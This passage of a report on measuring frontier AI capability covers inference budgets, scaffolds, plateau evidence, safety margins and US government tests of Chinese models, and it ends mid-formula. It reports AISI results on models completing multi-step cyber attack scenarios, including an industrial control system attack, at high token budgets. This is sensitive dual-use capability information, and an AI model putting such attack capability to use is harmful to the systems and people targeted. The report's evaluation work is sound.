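Letting a model submit more than one answer raised its score on all five main benchmarks, with gains ranging from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Telling the model whether each answer was correct made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether a model eventually succeeded.

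One reason may be that some tasks supply their own feedback. A model working on a command-line task can run its program and read the errors, so it often learns little more from being told that its answer is wrong. The models had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam and could check an answer only by thinking about it again.

McFadyen and colleagues also split a fixed total budget among ten separate attempts, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. At the largest budgets, splitting raised the average solve rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42 to 61 percent. It added 6 points on TerminalBench and 3 on both FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, where each attempt needs millions of tokens to make progress. Newer models tended to gain less, and some did worse. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all solved more tasks with one long attempt than with ten short ones.

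The largest gain was on HealthBench, where the success rate rose from 50 to 78 percent, but that figure is probably too high. HealthBench scores are continuous, so McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if it scored above a fixed threshold. The model that graded the answers scored 17 percent of them more than 0.2 higher than two stronger models did, and 18 percent more than 0.2 lower, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel in the average, but they don't cancel when the best of ten scores decides the result, because a single score that is too high can turn a failure into a success. The result for Humanity's Last Exam is much more reliable, since its grader wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers.

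### Cyber tasks

The clearest gains from very large budgets come from cybersecurity, where a model can test its own work. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI ran alongside the security company Irregular. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

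When a model's success rate rises by a fixed number of points with each tenfold increase in tokens, the trend has no natural stopping point below 100 percent. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million would have seen the model fail almost every time. The increase is about 18 points per tenfold rise in tokens, so if the trend continued, the model would reach 48 percent with 500 million.

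Larger budgets also improve performance on longer tasks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased performance by up to 59 percent. Performance did not plateau, and the person running the model needed no special skill. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps in one scenario, The Last Ones. In a second scenario, an attack on an industrial control system, even the newest models averaged fewer than 2 of 7 steps.

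Two months after the last of those seven models, Mythos Preview did much better. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial scenario in 3 of 10. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, Mythos Preview's curve on The Last Ones did level off within 100 million tokens, at a high but not perfect average. The curve for Sonnet 4.5, a much weaker model, also levelled off. A plateau can therefore mean either that a model has little left to gain on a task or that it is stuck.

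The budget also changes a model's estimated time horizon. AISI normally gives models 2.5 million tokens on its short cyber tasks. At that budget, it estimates that the leading models have an 80% time horizon of about 2 hours. The estimate rises to about 14 hours at 50 million tokens. Across the past year's models, the trend in time horizons is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

The evidence for a large increase is good, but 14 hours is only a rough, weakly supported estimate. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, so the estimate goes beyond anything AISI tested, and only six of the tasks take eight hours or more. AISI keeps the 2.5 million cap partly because the newest models succeed too often without it for AISI to calculate a horizon.

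### How tokens grow with the length of a task

Longer tasks need more tokens, and AISI has estimated how many more. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, it took the cheapest successful attempt by any model and compared the tokens used with the time a skilled person needs. The result is roughly a power law,

$$T = a\,h^{\alpha},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $h$ the human time, $a$ a constant and $\alpha$ between about 0.7 and 1.0. With $\alpha = 1$, a task that takes a person ten times as long costs ten times as many tokens. With $\alpha = 0.7$, it costs about five times as many.

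AISI illustrates this with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures are best read as rough orders of magnitude, because they rise faster than the formula allows. For a 60-fold increase in task length, from a minute to an hour, the formula predicts that token use grows by a factor of 18 to 60, but going from thousands to millions takes a factor of at least 100.

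The true exponent may also be higher, because the data include only successful attempts and every attempt had a token limit. Long tasks that needed more tokens than the limit are missing, so the long tasks in the data are those that needed relatively few tokens. Human times are also uncertain. AISI put The Last Ones at 14 hours in one publication and at 20 hours in a later one.

Even so, a verifying state can use the power law to choose a budget before it starts testing. Suppose that a one-hour task takes 1 million tokens and the state is worried about tasks that take a person a working month, or about 160 hours. It should allow at least 35 million tokens per attempt if $\alpha$ is 0.7, and 160 million if $\alpha$ is 1. These figures are for the successes that used the fewest tokens, so a sensible budget would be several times larger. The state would learn nothing useful about such tasks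 from a test that stops at 10 million tokens.

The law also helps explain why some curves flatten. If the longest task in a benchmark takes two hours, a capable model will solve nearly everything it can within a few million tokens, and the curve will then level off, regardless of how well the model could do on a month-long task. A curve can also flatten over some range of budgets and then rise again because the benchmark has no tasks of the corresponding length. No model that AISI had tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

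### Evidence that more tokens stop helping

Some evidence that very large budgets add little comes from software engineering. In November 2025, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget it had used until then, and estimated a 50 percent time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Extra tokens kept improving the model's performance up to the full budget, but only modestly beyond 5 million, and METR concluded that a still larger budget was unlikely to help.

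That conflicts with AISI's results less than it seems to. Most of the tasks that this model could do were short, so under the power law they would need a few million tokens at most. The scaffold also used more tokens for each action because OpenAI's API did not let METR request several candidate actions at once, so the 32 million tokens covered fewer actions than they otherwise would have. But AISI itself cites METR's results as a sign that the gains it found in cybersecurity may not extend to all software tasks.

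Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) present a stronger challenge in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*. They gave agents tasks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use, and made them keep working until their context reached a set length. Scores generally rose at first, then levelled off or fell. Agents often solved a task with a short context but failed it with a longer one.

Part of the disagreement with McFadyen and colleagues comes from scoring. Li and colleagues started a new run for each budget and scored the agent's final result, so an agent that abandoned a correct answer lost credit for it. Their curves can therefore fall as the budget grows, which isn't possible under McFadyen and colleagues' scoring. McFadyen and colleagues' curves are more useful to an owner who has an answer checker, and Li and colleagues' curves are more useful to an owner without one.

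The budgets are also hard to compare. Li and colleagues measured context length, in one case between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, rather than total tokens used. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens and the scaffold resends the whole history, the context reaches 112,000 tokens after 56 turns, by which point the model has read about 3 million tokens in total. So these experiments use larger budgets than they first appear to, but they end at about the point where compaction would let an agent run for much longer.

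For each increase in budget, Li and colleagues calculate the average gain per task and a lower confidence limit on that gain. They define the plateau as the budget reached by the last increase whose lower limit is above zero. For Qwen3-235B on search tasks, every increase from 64,000 to 112,000 tokens of context had a lower limit above zero. The lower limit for the increase from 112,000 to 128,000 was $-4.5$ points, so they put the plateau at 112,000.

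This is the wrong test for a verifying state. A lower confidence limit below zero means that the data don't establish a gain, which can easily happen with 189 tasks and one run of each. The gain could still be large. With this definition, a smaller and noisier experiment would tend to show an earlier plateau. To bound what a larger budget would add, the evaluator needs a low upper confidence limit on the gain.

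### Gains that depend on an answer checker

Li and colleagues also let agents make several separate attempts. Going from one attempt to four raised the share of tasks with at least one correct result by about half, but the agents often failed to pick out the correct result. They tested two selection methods, pairwise comparison and majority vote, and both fell well short of picking a correct result whenever there was one. Using GPT-5 as an outside judge generally worked worse than letting a model judge its own attempts.

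An imperfect answer checker also sets a ceiling. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed that if a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, there is a limit to the accuracy that repeated sampling can reach, however large the budget. Suppose that on each attempt a model produces a correct answer that passes the check with probability $p$, and a wrong answer that passes with probability $f$. If the system tries again until something passes, the chance that the accepted answer is correct is

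$$\frac{p}{p+f}.$$

When $p$ and $f$ are both 1 percent, the owner ends up with a correct answer half the time, and a thousand times as much computing power would not change that rate. The repeated-attempt formula does not include this limit.

Repeated attempts don't help on some tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and failed every time on another third. Its results varied between runs on the remaining third. METR runs each task only six times, so GPT-5 may succeed on some of the tasks it always failed if given more attempts.

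### A billion tokens on one task

MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, has the largest inference budgets of any public test. An agent receives a program that it can run but not read, along with documentation and some example tests, and must write a new program that behaves identically. It can run the example tests on its code any number of times, but to succeed it must also pass hidden tests, which make up about a third of the total.

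In its original paper, Epoch AI allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt on all but the largest programs. It now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days on its leaderboard. AISI notes that one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not make.

In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, for $251. Epoch AI thinks the same job would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. The new version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, but it failed the task because the benchmark requires passing every test. One run on a larger program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. In June 2026, Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56 percent of tasks solved, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

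The programs are open source, so the models had probably seen many of them in training. Epoch AI screened for memorised code and found that models rebuilt some programs they had apparently not memorised and failed on some that they had. Memorisation may therefore have helped, but it is unlikely to explain all the results. MirrorCode also suits large budgets unusually well because it supplies an exact specification and a fast answer checker, which few government tasks do.

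The price of a run limits how well a test can measure rare successes. Guarding against an owner who makes 1,000 attempts takes about 58,000 trials of a task. AISI's cyber runs cost about $10 each on average with a 50 million token limit, so the trials would cost about $580,000 per task, which a government can afford. At $2,600 a run, the same trials would cost about $150 million. For the longest tasks, a verifying state will have to accept a few runs and a much weaker statistical claim.

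### How much recent progress comes from inference

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much of the benefit of reasoning models comes from longer reasoning. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Sonnet 3.7 with the later version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was the model it was trained from. He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different output lengths, then read off its score at the older model's output length. He attributed the difference between the two models at that length to training, and the rest of the improvement to using more tokens.

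| Benchmark | Gain from training | Gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The column for more tokens compares the same weights at shorter and longer answer lengths. On the last benchmark, an evaluator who kept Sonnet 3.7's answers as short as the older model's would have missed 45 points. But the estimate comes from one pair of models, now old, and three benchmarks of short questions. Training also taught the newer model to use long reasoning productively, so the two shares are not fully separate causes, and the older model would not necessarily have gained 45 points if allowed to write more.

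Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two explanations for rising token use. A model may use more tokens on the same task, or it may take on larger tasks, which need more tokens. Only the first brings the cost of AI closer to the cost of human labour. The post suggests that most progress in 2025 probably consisted of models taking on larger tasks, though its charts use invented data to illustrate the idea.

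AISI's power law supports that view for software and cybersecurity. An exponent of 1 or less means the successful attempts that use the fewest tokens need no more tokens per hour of human work on long tasks than on short ones. The time horizons suggest that both explanations are partly right. AISI estimated that twenty times the budget extended the horizon sevenfold, from 2 to 14 hours. The extension would have been twentyfold if tokens and task length grew in proportion, so each extra hour took more tokens than the one before.

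Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes a different objection, that high costs do not last. It estimates that the price of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27 percent on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost.

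Much of that fall comes from newer models, which doesn't help the owner of an old set of weights. Better chips and more efficient software do help, so a bound that relies on a budget being too expensive will weaken over time, but at a slower rate than Epoch AI's figure. If the tested state can switch to a newer model, the full rate applies.

### Does a plateau in one scaffold bound another?

Suppose an evaluator raises the budget $b$ in its own scaffold $s_0$ until $C(w, s_0, t_0, b)$ levels off at $c$. This is good evidence that the owner would gain little by running that scaffold for longer. The verifying state wants to conclude that $C(w, s, t_0, b)$ also stays near $c$ in other scaffolds $s$ with the same tools.

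In the data of McFadyen and colleagues, small changes to the procedure moved the plateau while the weights stayed the same. On Humanity's Last Exam, Opus 4's score levelled off before 5 million tokens without feedback, but was still rising at the cap when the scaffold reported to the model whether each answer was correct. Splitting the budget into ten attempts raised the average score by 19 points, although most of the models had levelled off in single attempts without feedback. Both changes require an answer checker, which an owner may well have.

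Li and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion. They tested two models with three ways of extending a run: telling the agent to continue, having it summarise its progress before each turn, and giving it comments from GPT-5. Performance levelled off or fell with all three, and they infer that the plateau is an inherent limit of long runs. But the better methods raised the whole performance curve, most clearly in coding. The height of the plateau therefore depended on the method, and a verifying state needs to know that height. The comparison using GPT-5's comments also changed the tools, because it added another model. Li and colleagues did not test newer methods that compress the context, which are among those most likely to extend a run.

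Results depended on the scaffold in other cases too. METR's preliminary runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex gave a time horizon of less than an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold, although the two sets of tasks were not identical. In the medical tests described earlier, GPT-OSS-120B gave up almost at once in Codex but not in Claude Code. A larger budget in Codex would have made no difference, because the model had stopped using the budget it had. By contrast, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found nearly equal results for Opus 4.5 in two scaffolds, so a plateau in one would have been reasonable evidence of a plateau in the other.

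No published experiment has run leading models in many different scaffolds at budgets of tens of millions of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues used one scaffold in their main experiment, and they warn that the plateaus they found may come from the procedure. The evidence is still enough to reject a general inference from a plateau in one scaffold to a limit in others. A plateau limits how much a larger budget can be expected to help in the scaffold tested, and that limit applies to another scaffold only if there is a separate reason to think the two would fail in the same way.

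How failed attempts end can indicate whether another scaffold might help. Without feedback, between 92 and 100 percent of attempts on four of the five main benchmarks ended because the model repeated itself, not because it ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench, about a third used up the budget. If a curve flattens because the model keeps submitting the same answer, the model has stopped finding new approaches in that scaffold. A planner, a fresh start or a second copy with different instructions might produce some. If the model instead tries many different approaches, checks each properly and still fails, there is less for another scaffold to fix.

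A verifying state would learn more by testing several scaffolds at several budgets and taking the highest score at each budget. If that combined curve levels off and the scaffolds are different enough, the plateau is much stronger evidence than a plateau in any single scaffold's curve. The evaluator can't reliably save money by picking the best scaffold from small-budget runs and raising the budget only for that one, because the ranking can change as the budget grows. On TerminalBench, one long attempt beat ten short ones at small total budgets, and the ten short attempts did better only once the total budget reached somewhere between 5 million and 10 million tokens.

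## Statistical estimates of the capability that tests miss

A verifying state can't try every scaffold, tool and budget, but it might be able to estimate how much capability its tests missed. Many models have scored much higher when tested by one team than by another. If such gaps followed a stable pattern, the state could add a typical gap to its own result.

In the notation introduced earlier, the capability that a test misses is $C^* - C(w, s_0, t_0, b_0)$. Nobody knows $C^*$, so researchers can only compare a score with the best one published at the time, and the gaps they record are probably too small.

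### Separate trends for weak and strong elicitation

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold with a shell, Python, a file editor, and a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. It solved about 33 percent of the tasks, well below the 62.2 percent solved by the best public scaffold known to use the model.

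Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores for weak and strong elicitation separately. The method has two steps:

1. They take models' ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. These are Elo ratings, as in chess. Using only models that outrated every earlier model, they fit a straight line $z = cx + d$, where $x$ is the release date and $z$ the rating.
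2. They fit an S-shaped curve from rating to benchmark score, $y = \sigma(gz + h)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The low forecast uses 17 models in the simple scaffold. The high forecast adds results from public leaderboards.

The method then predicts a rating from a future date, and two scores from that rating. Pimpale and colleagues compared six such methods on past results from 38 models. This method had a typical error of about 10 points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from the date. But the results came mostly from question-and-answer benchmarks, not agent tasks, and some of the test periods lasted only two months.

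The forecast for January 2026 was 54 percent with weak elicitation and 87 percent with strong elicitation. The first figure was much too low, since Opus 4.5, already available by then, scored 76.8 percent in mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold of about 100 lines. The second seems to have been somewhat too high. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of published tests, uses 80.8 percent, from the newer Opus 4.6, as the published ceiling in April 2026.

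The forecasts differed by 33 points, but Opus 4.5 gained less than 1 point from the more elaborate OpenHands. If a verifying state had tested Opus 4.5 in the simple scaffold and added the 29 points that separated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two results, it would have estimated a success rate of 106 percent. It could avoid such impossible results by working with odds instead. The better scaffold multiplied Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds of success by about 3.3, and the same factor would raise Opus 4.5 from 76.8 to 92 percent. No public scaffold described here came close to that rate.

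The two simple scaffolds differ, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that they had left out recent advances in inference compute. Newer models may also have learned in training to do what once required an elaborate scaffold. Whatever the cause, the 2024 gap was a poor guide to a model released a year later.

The gap also varied between benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the high forecast reached 90 percent in March 2026 and the low one in January 2028, 22 months later. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the two dates were only six months apart. Pimpale and colleagues think the gap was smaller there because people had put far less effort into getting good results on Cybench. If so, a small gap can mean that nobody has tried very hard. For example, public records could show almost no gap on a task of military interest because no one outside government has worked on it.

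### Predicting scores across many set-ups

With results from enough different set-ups, an evaluator might hope to predict how a model will perform in a new one. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collected results from eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. It aimed to save money by running only some of a benchmark's tasks and predicting the score on all of them. An "agent" here is a model in a particular scaffold.

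Ndzomga fitted the predictions on some agents and tested them on others. In the hardest test relevant to this report, the second group was all the agents that used one particular scaffold.

| Agents left out of the fitting | Accuracy of predicted scores ($R^2$) | Rank correlation | Pairs of agents in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 0.90 | 0.95 | about 92% |
| All agents with one scaffold | 0.65 | 0.92 | 90% |
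| A random fifth | 0.54 | 0.90 | 92% |

An $R^2$ of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than predicting the average score for every agent. On one web-browsing benchmark, $R^2$ fell below zero for an unfamiliar scaffold while the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. The table uses the best way of choosing tasks for each benchmark. Averaged over all the ways Ndzomga tried, $R^2$ for an unfamiliar scaffold was 0.50 and the rank correlation was 0.87.

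The change of scaffold is probably not the only reason the predictions got worse. $R^2$ was even lower for a random fifth of the agents, whose scaffolds had not been deliberately excluded from the fitting. $R^2$ compares the errors with the spread of scores in the group, so it can be low for a small group of similar agents even when the errors are modest. Seven of the eight benchmarks also had only two scaffolds each.

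Ndzomga found that an agent's results on some tasks predict its rank on the whole benchmark in the same scaffold, but the order of models may not hold when the scaffold changes. On the harder GAIA questions, Starace found that a different model scored highest in each of three scaffolds: GPT-5.5 in ReAct, Opus 4.7 in planner-actor-rater and Gemini 3.1 Pro in planner-then-executor.

A stable ranking would still help a state judge whether it is ahead of a rival. The state could run both countries' models in the same scaffold on a few dozen tasks and compare the results. But the 90 percent figure averages over all pairs of agents, including many that are far apart and easy to order. Two leading states would probably have models of similar strength, and such pairs are the most likely to be ranked wrongly.

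Even a perfect ranking doesn't set an upper limit on either system's capability. Suppose state A's model scores 30 percent and state B's scores 40. The full systems might score 35 and 45, or 85 and 95, with the order unchanged. The order could also reverse if A has much better tools. Ndzomga advises against using the method for claims about absolute capability.

### From cheap runs to expensive ones

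Ndzomga's best method keeps only tasks solved in 30 to 70 percent of earlier attempts. On seven of the benchmarks, this removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks. The savings are worthwhile because one run of a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified cost a median of $163 and as much as $1,600.

But the method drops the hardest tasks, which are the ones a verifying state cares about most. When Ndzomga selected only the hardest tasks, the predictions were much worse than guessing the mean ($R^2 = -3.36$). If every agent fails a task, the results can't show which came close. Dropping such tasks matters little for a leaderboard, but a government that wants to know whether a rival can do them needs other evidence.

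The same difficulty arises when an evaluator runs a model with small token budgets and extrapolates to large ones. For example, an evaluator might have to estimate a model's score with 1 billion tokens after seeing it score 10 percent with 1 million and 20 percent with 10 million.

- If the score rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase, it reaches 40 percent.
- If it follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of the budget, it reaches 56 percent.
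- If it has already levelled off, it stays at 20 percent.

All three curves pass exactly through both points. More runs with small token budgets would show the curve's shape below 10 million tokens more clearly, but the three curves could still diverge above that.

Extending a result from old models to new ones is even riskier. In the 2024 experiment described earlier, METR's agents stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, but AISI later found that newer models were still improving at far larger budgets.

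An evaluator can test its own extrapolation. For example, it could use runs of up to 10 million tokens to predict the score at 100 million, record the prediction, and then do a few runs at the larger budget. A close match would give some support for extending the curve a little further with the same scaffold, but not for applying it to a different one.

### What an audit of published tests measures

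Gringras and Salahshoor asked how far published research lags behind the best available AI. From 112,303 records, they selected 18,574 papers that tested a named language model, mostly in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They could read the full text of 4,766.

They scored the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI sets GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models have any meaning. Sonnet 3.7 scores 142.0, for example, and Opus 4.5 scores 149.9. If $I$ is a model's index score, the gap for each paper is

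$$I(\text{best model available at the time of the test}) - I(\text{model tested}).$$

Gringras and Salahshoor give the median gap as 10.85 points in their abstract and as 10.45 points, across 12,668 papers, in their results. Starace cites the 10.85 figure as a finding from 4,766 papers, but 4,766 is only the number of papers with readable full text. Both figures are larger than the 7.9-point difference between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.5.

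This figure measures how old or weak the tested models were. Gringras and Salahshoor call it a "publication elicitation gap", but it is not an elicitation gap in the sense used here, because a team that ran the best model of the day with a terrible prompt and no tools would have a gap of zero. A verifying state that receives a rival's newest weights doesn't have the problem of outdated or weak models, so adding 10 points to its result would make no sense.

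The size of the gap also depends heavily on when the tests took place, and fewer than one in five of the full texts gave a date. For the other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. The median rises to 14.84 points if they assume no delay and falls to 3.83 if they assume a year. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and had usable index scores, the median was 3.52. The headline figure may well be too high, although papers that give dates may differ from the rest in other ways.

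The audit's findings on missing details are more useful to a verifying state. Only 21 percent of the full texts on models with a reasoning mode stated whether that mode was on, and 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to their model. Anyone who wants to estimate elicitation gaps from published research needs those settings.

Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how poor choices might together lower a score on SWE-bench Verified. They start from Opus 4.6's 80.8 percent and multiply by nine factors, whose product is about 0.123, to reach 9.9 percent. Three factors involve switching to an older model. They estimated the other six from the nearest public results and assumed that all nine act independently. They offer the calculation only as an illustration, and reversing it to estimate what a poor test missed can give impossible scores. For example, a state that measured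 30 percent in a poor set-up and divided by 0.123 would get 244 percent.

### Adding a safety margin

A safety margin allows for capability that tests missed. In an example protocol for judging the risks of autonomous AI, METR (2024) proposed adjusting a model's measured score for later improvements and comparing the adjusted score with a danger threshold.

The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, and each level after that covers tasks four times as long, up to about 256 hours. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds the seven averages to get a total $L$. The model's horizon in hours is then

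$$H = \frac{4^L}{60}.$$

This calculation differs from the one used for the fitted time horizons described earlier. In one of METR's sample profiles, a model succeeds on 100, 94, 80, 50 and 10 percent of tasks in the first five levels and on none in the last two. Written as fractions, these success rates add up to 3.34, which gives a horizon of 1.7 hours.

Suppose a government considers 8 hours dangerous. The table applies several possible margins to the same model, and no success rate can exceed 100 percent.

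| Margin | Adjusted $L$ | Adjusted horizon | Below 8 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.34 | 1.7 hours | Yes |
| 8 points at every level, the gain in METR's 2024 experiment | 3.80 | 3.2 hours | Yes |
| 29 points, only at levels where the model sometimes succeeds | 4.18 | 5.5 hours | Yes |
| 29 points at every level | 4.76 | 12.2 hours | No |
| Seven times the horizon, as AISI found with twenty times the budget | 4.74 | 12.0 hours | No |

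Each margin has some basis in published results, but some put the model above the threshold and others below it. The two 29-point rows differ only in whether they assume better elicitation would help with tasks longer than 16 hours. The model failed all of those tasks, so its scores don't indicate which assumption is right. A margin taken from one model could also be far off for another, because Starace's scaffold gaps varied widely between models.

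METR suggested that a measured horizon below 1 hour made catastrophic harm unlikely, even if the developer then scaled the model up fourfold. It did not recommend a particular margin or feel able to defend a full set of thresholds. The 1-hour rule was cautious in 2024, but it is little help with today's leading models, which can do much longer tasks.

### Margins from a model's own failures

Evaluators can set a margin by using a gap from another model or by examining the tested model's own failures. In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) suggests reading the records of failed runs and sorting the failures by how easily someone could fix them.

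*Spurious* failures, such as refusing to help or submitting an answer without checking it, have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. *Real* failures, such as misunderstanding a technical concept, have no obvious fix. *Tradeoffs* are failures where a fix for one task might make the model worse at another. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but checking less could lead to mistakes on other tasks. The evaluator either repairs spurious failures or counts them as successes, and may do the same with tradeoffs.

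Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 tasks, and its 70 failures include 15 spurious failures, 10 tradeoffs and 45 real failures. Counting the spurious failures as successes gives an adjusted score of 45 percent, and counting the tradeoffs as well gives 55 percent. This margin comes from the model and tasks in question, which is a clear advantage over the margins in the table. But a real failure might disappear with a tool or method the evaluator has never seen. METR describes the guidelines as reasoned guesses and had not carried out a full evaluation with them.

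### Margins that grow with time

A state that keeps a copy of a rival's weights also has to allow for ways of improving the model that don't exist yet. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate how quickly such methods improve a fixed model. Their best fit to results from 2020 to 2023 was a tenfold increase in compute-equivalent gain per year. At that rate, two years of better tools, prompts and scaffolds would improve the model as much as training the original with a hundred times the computing power.

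The estimate depends on how well different methods work together. Lifland and colleagues put the methods into five categories, order the categories' gains from largest to smallest, $C_0$ to $C_4$, and combine them as

$$C_0 \times C_1^{M} \times C_2^{M^2} \times C_3^{M^3} \times C_4^{M^4}.$$

They call their choice of $M = 0.6$ arbitrary. With the category totals they list up to late 2023, the formula gives a combined gain of about 45,000 for $M = 0.6$ and about 1,200 for $M = 0.3$. They conclude that the data are insufficient and that researchers need to run experiments on how the methods combine. A verifying state can reasonably infer that its margin should grow with time, but not how fast.

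### Past gaps and a well-funded state

The most serious objection to these margins is that they come from the wrong population. The gaps on record come from academics, companies and leaderboard entrants. An average of those gaps, however precise, may not apply to a state with a thousand engineers, years of time and its own classified tools.

METR's reasoning has the same limit. METR argues that if a developer's team can't get much more out of a model in a month, this is moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains "without a large effort". But a rival state might make a large effort, and METR designed its protocol for a small team with a few million dollars.

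Spending more does not always widen the gap, since commercial coding scaffolds sometimes only tied with simple ones. But engineering on a public benchmark cannot show how much access to a classified archive would add.

METR recommends checking margins afterwards, by having another team try to beat the result and by comparing the projection with what the model later achieves. A verifying state can do this for public models but not for a rival's secret system. It could approximate the check by running an experiment on itself. One team would test a model for three weeks with public tools, and another would spend a year on the same weights with the government's own data, simulators and computing power. The difference between their results would be only one estimate from one state, but it would come from the relevant kind of organisation.

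## Government tests of foreign models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), already tests a rival state's AI models and publishes the results. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick formed CAISI from the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, and NIST calls it CAISSI in its newest notices.

Between September 2025 and September 2026, CAISI published tests of eight Chinese models. Seven had downloadable weights when the results came out, and the eighth's weights were due within days. A government would normally have much less access to another state's secret system, so these reports show what a government can learn under good conditions.

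### From separate scores to a lag in months

CAISI's first report, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks covering capability, security and censorship. CAISI found the widest capability gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best US model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In December, CAISI published eight capability scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40 percent on the security benchmark Cybench, against 73.5 percent for GPT-5, but it scored about a point higher than GPT-5 on one set of competition mathematics problems.

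Neither report combined its scores into an overall measure. CAISI (2026) did so in its April 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones.

### How CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI ran the weights on cloud servers it controlled, using Nvidia H200 and B200 chips. It followed DeepSeek's recommended settings for the system prompt, context length, output limit and output randomness, and let the model reason for as long as its highest setting allowed.

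A wrong setting or a corrupted file can make a good model look poor. CAISI checked for this by rerunning GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and reproduced the score DeepSeek had published. This is good evidence that the weights were working properly, but it doesn't test the agent scaffold, because the questions require no tools or agent loop.

For tasks that needed an agent, CAISI used the ReAct loop built into Inspect, AISI's testing software. It capped each attempt at 500,000 weighted tokens on SWE-bench Verified and 1 million on two of its own benchmarks: PortBench, in which a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language, and CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult security challenges.

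A weighted token is not the same as an ordinary one. If $O$ is the number of output tokens, $U$ the number of distinct input tokens and $I$ the total input including everything the model reads again, the weighted count is

$$W = O + 0.23\,U + 0.02\,I.$$

In the hundred-pass loop described at the start of this report, the history grows to 200,000 tokens and the model reads about 10 million in all. If the model wrote 50,000 of those 200,000, then $W$ is about 50,000 + 46,000 + 200,000, or roughly 300,000. A cap of 1 million weighted tokens can therefore cover tens of millions of ordinary tokens when most of them are old history. A model that writes long reasoning before every step will reach the cap much sooner. AISI found some successes only above 10 million ordinary tokens, and CAISI's cap would have let some attempts reach that range and stopped others well before it.

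### The statistics behind eight months

CAISI combined the scores with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Psychologists use it to estimate how able students are and how hard exam questions are from a table of right and wrong answers. CAISI treated models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. In its version, model $i$ has a single ability $\theta_i$, task $j$ has a single difficulty $\delta_j$, and the model solves the task with probability

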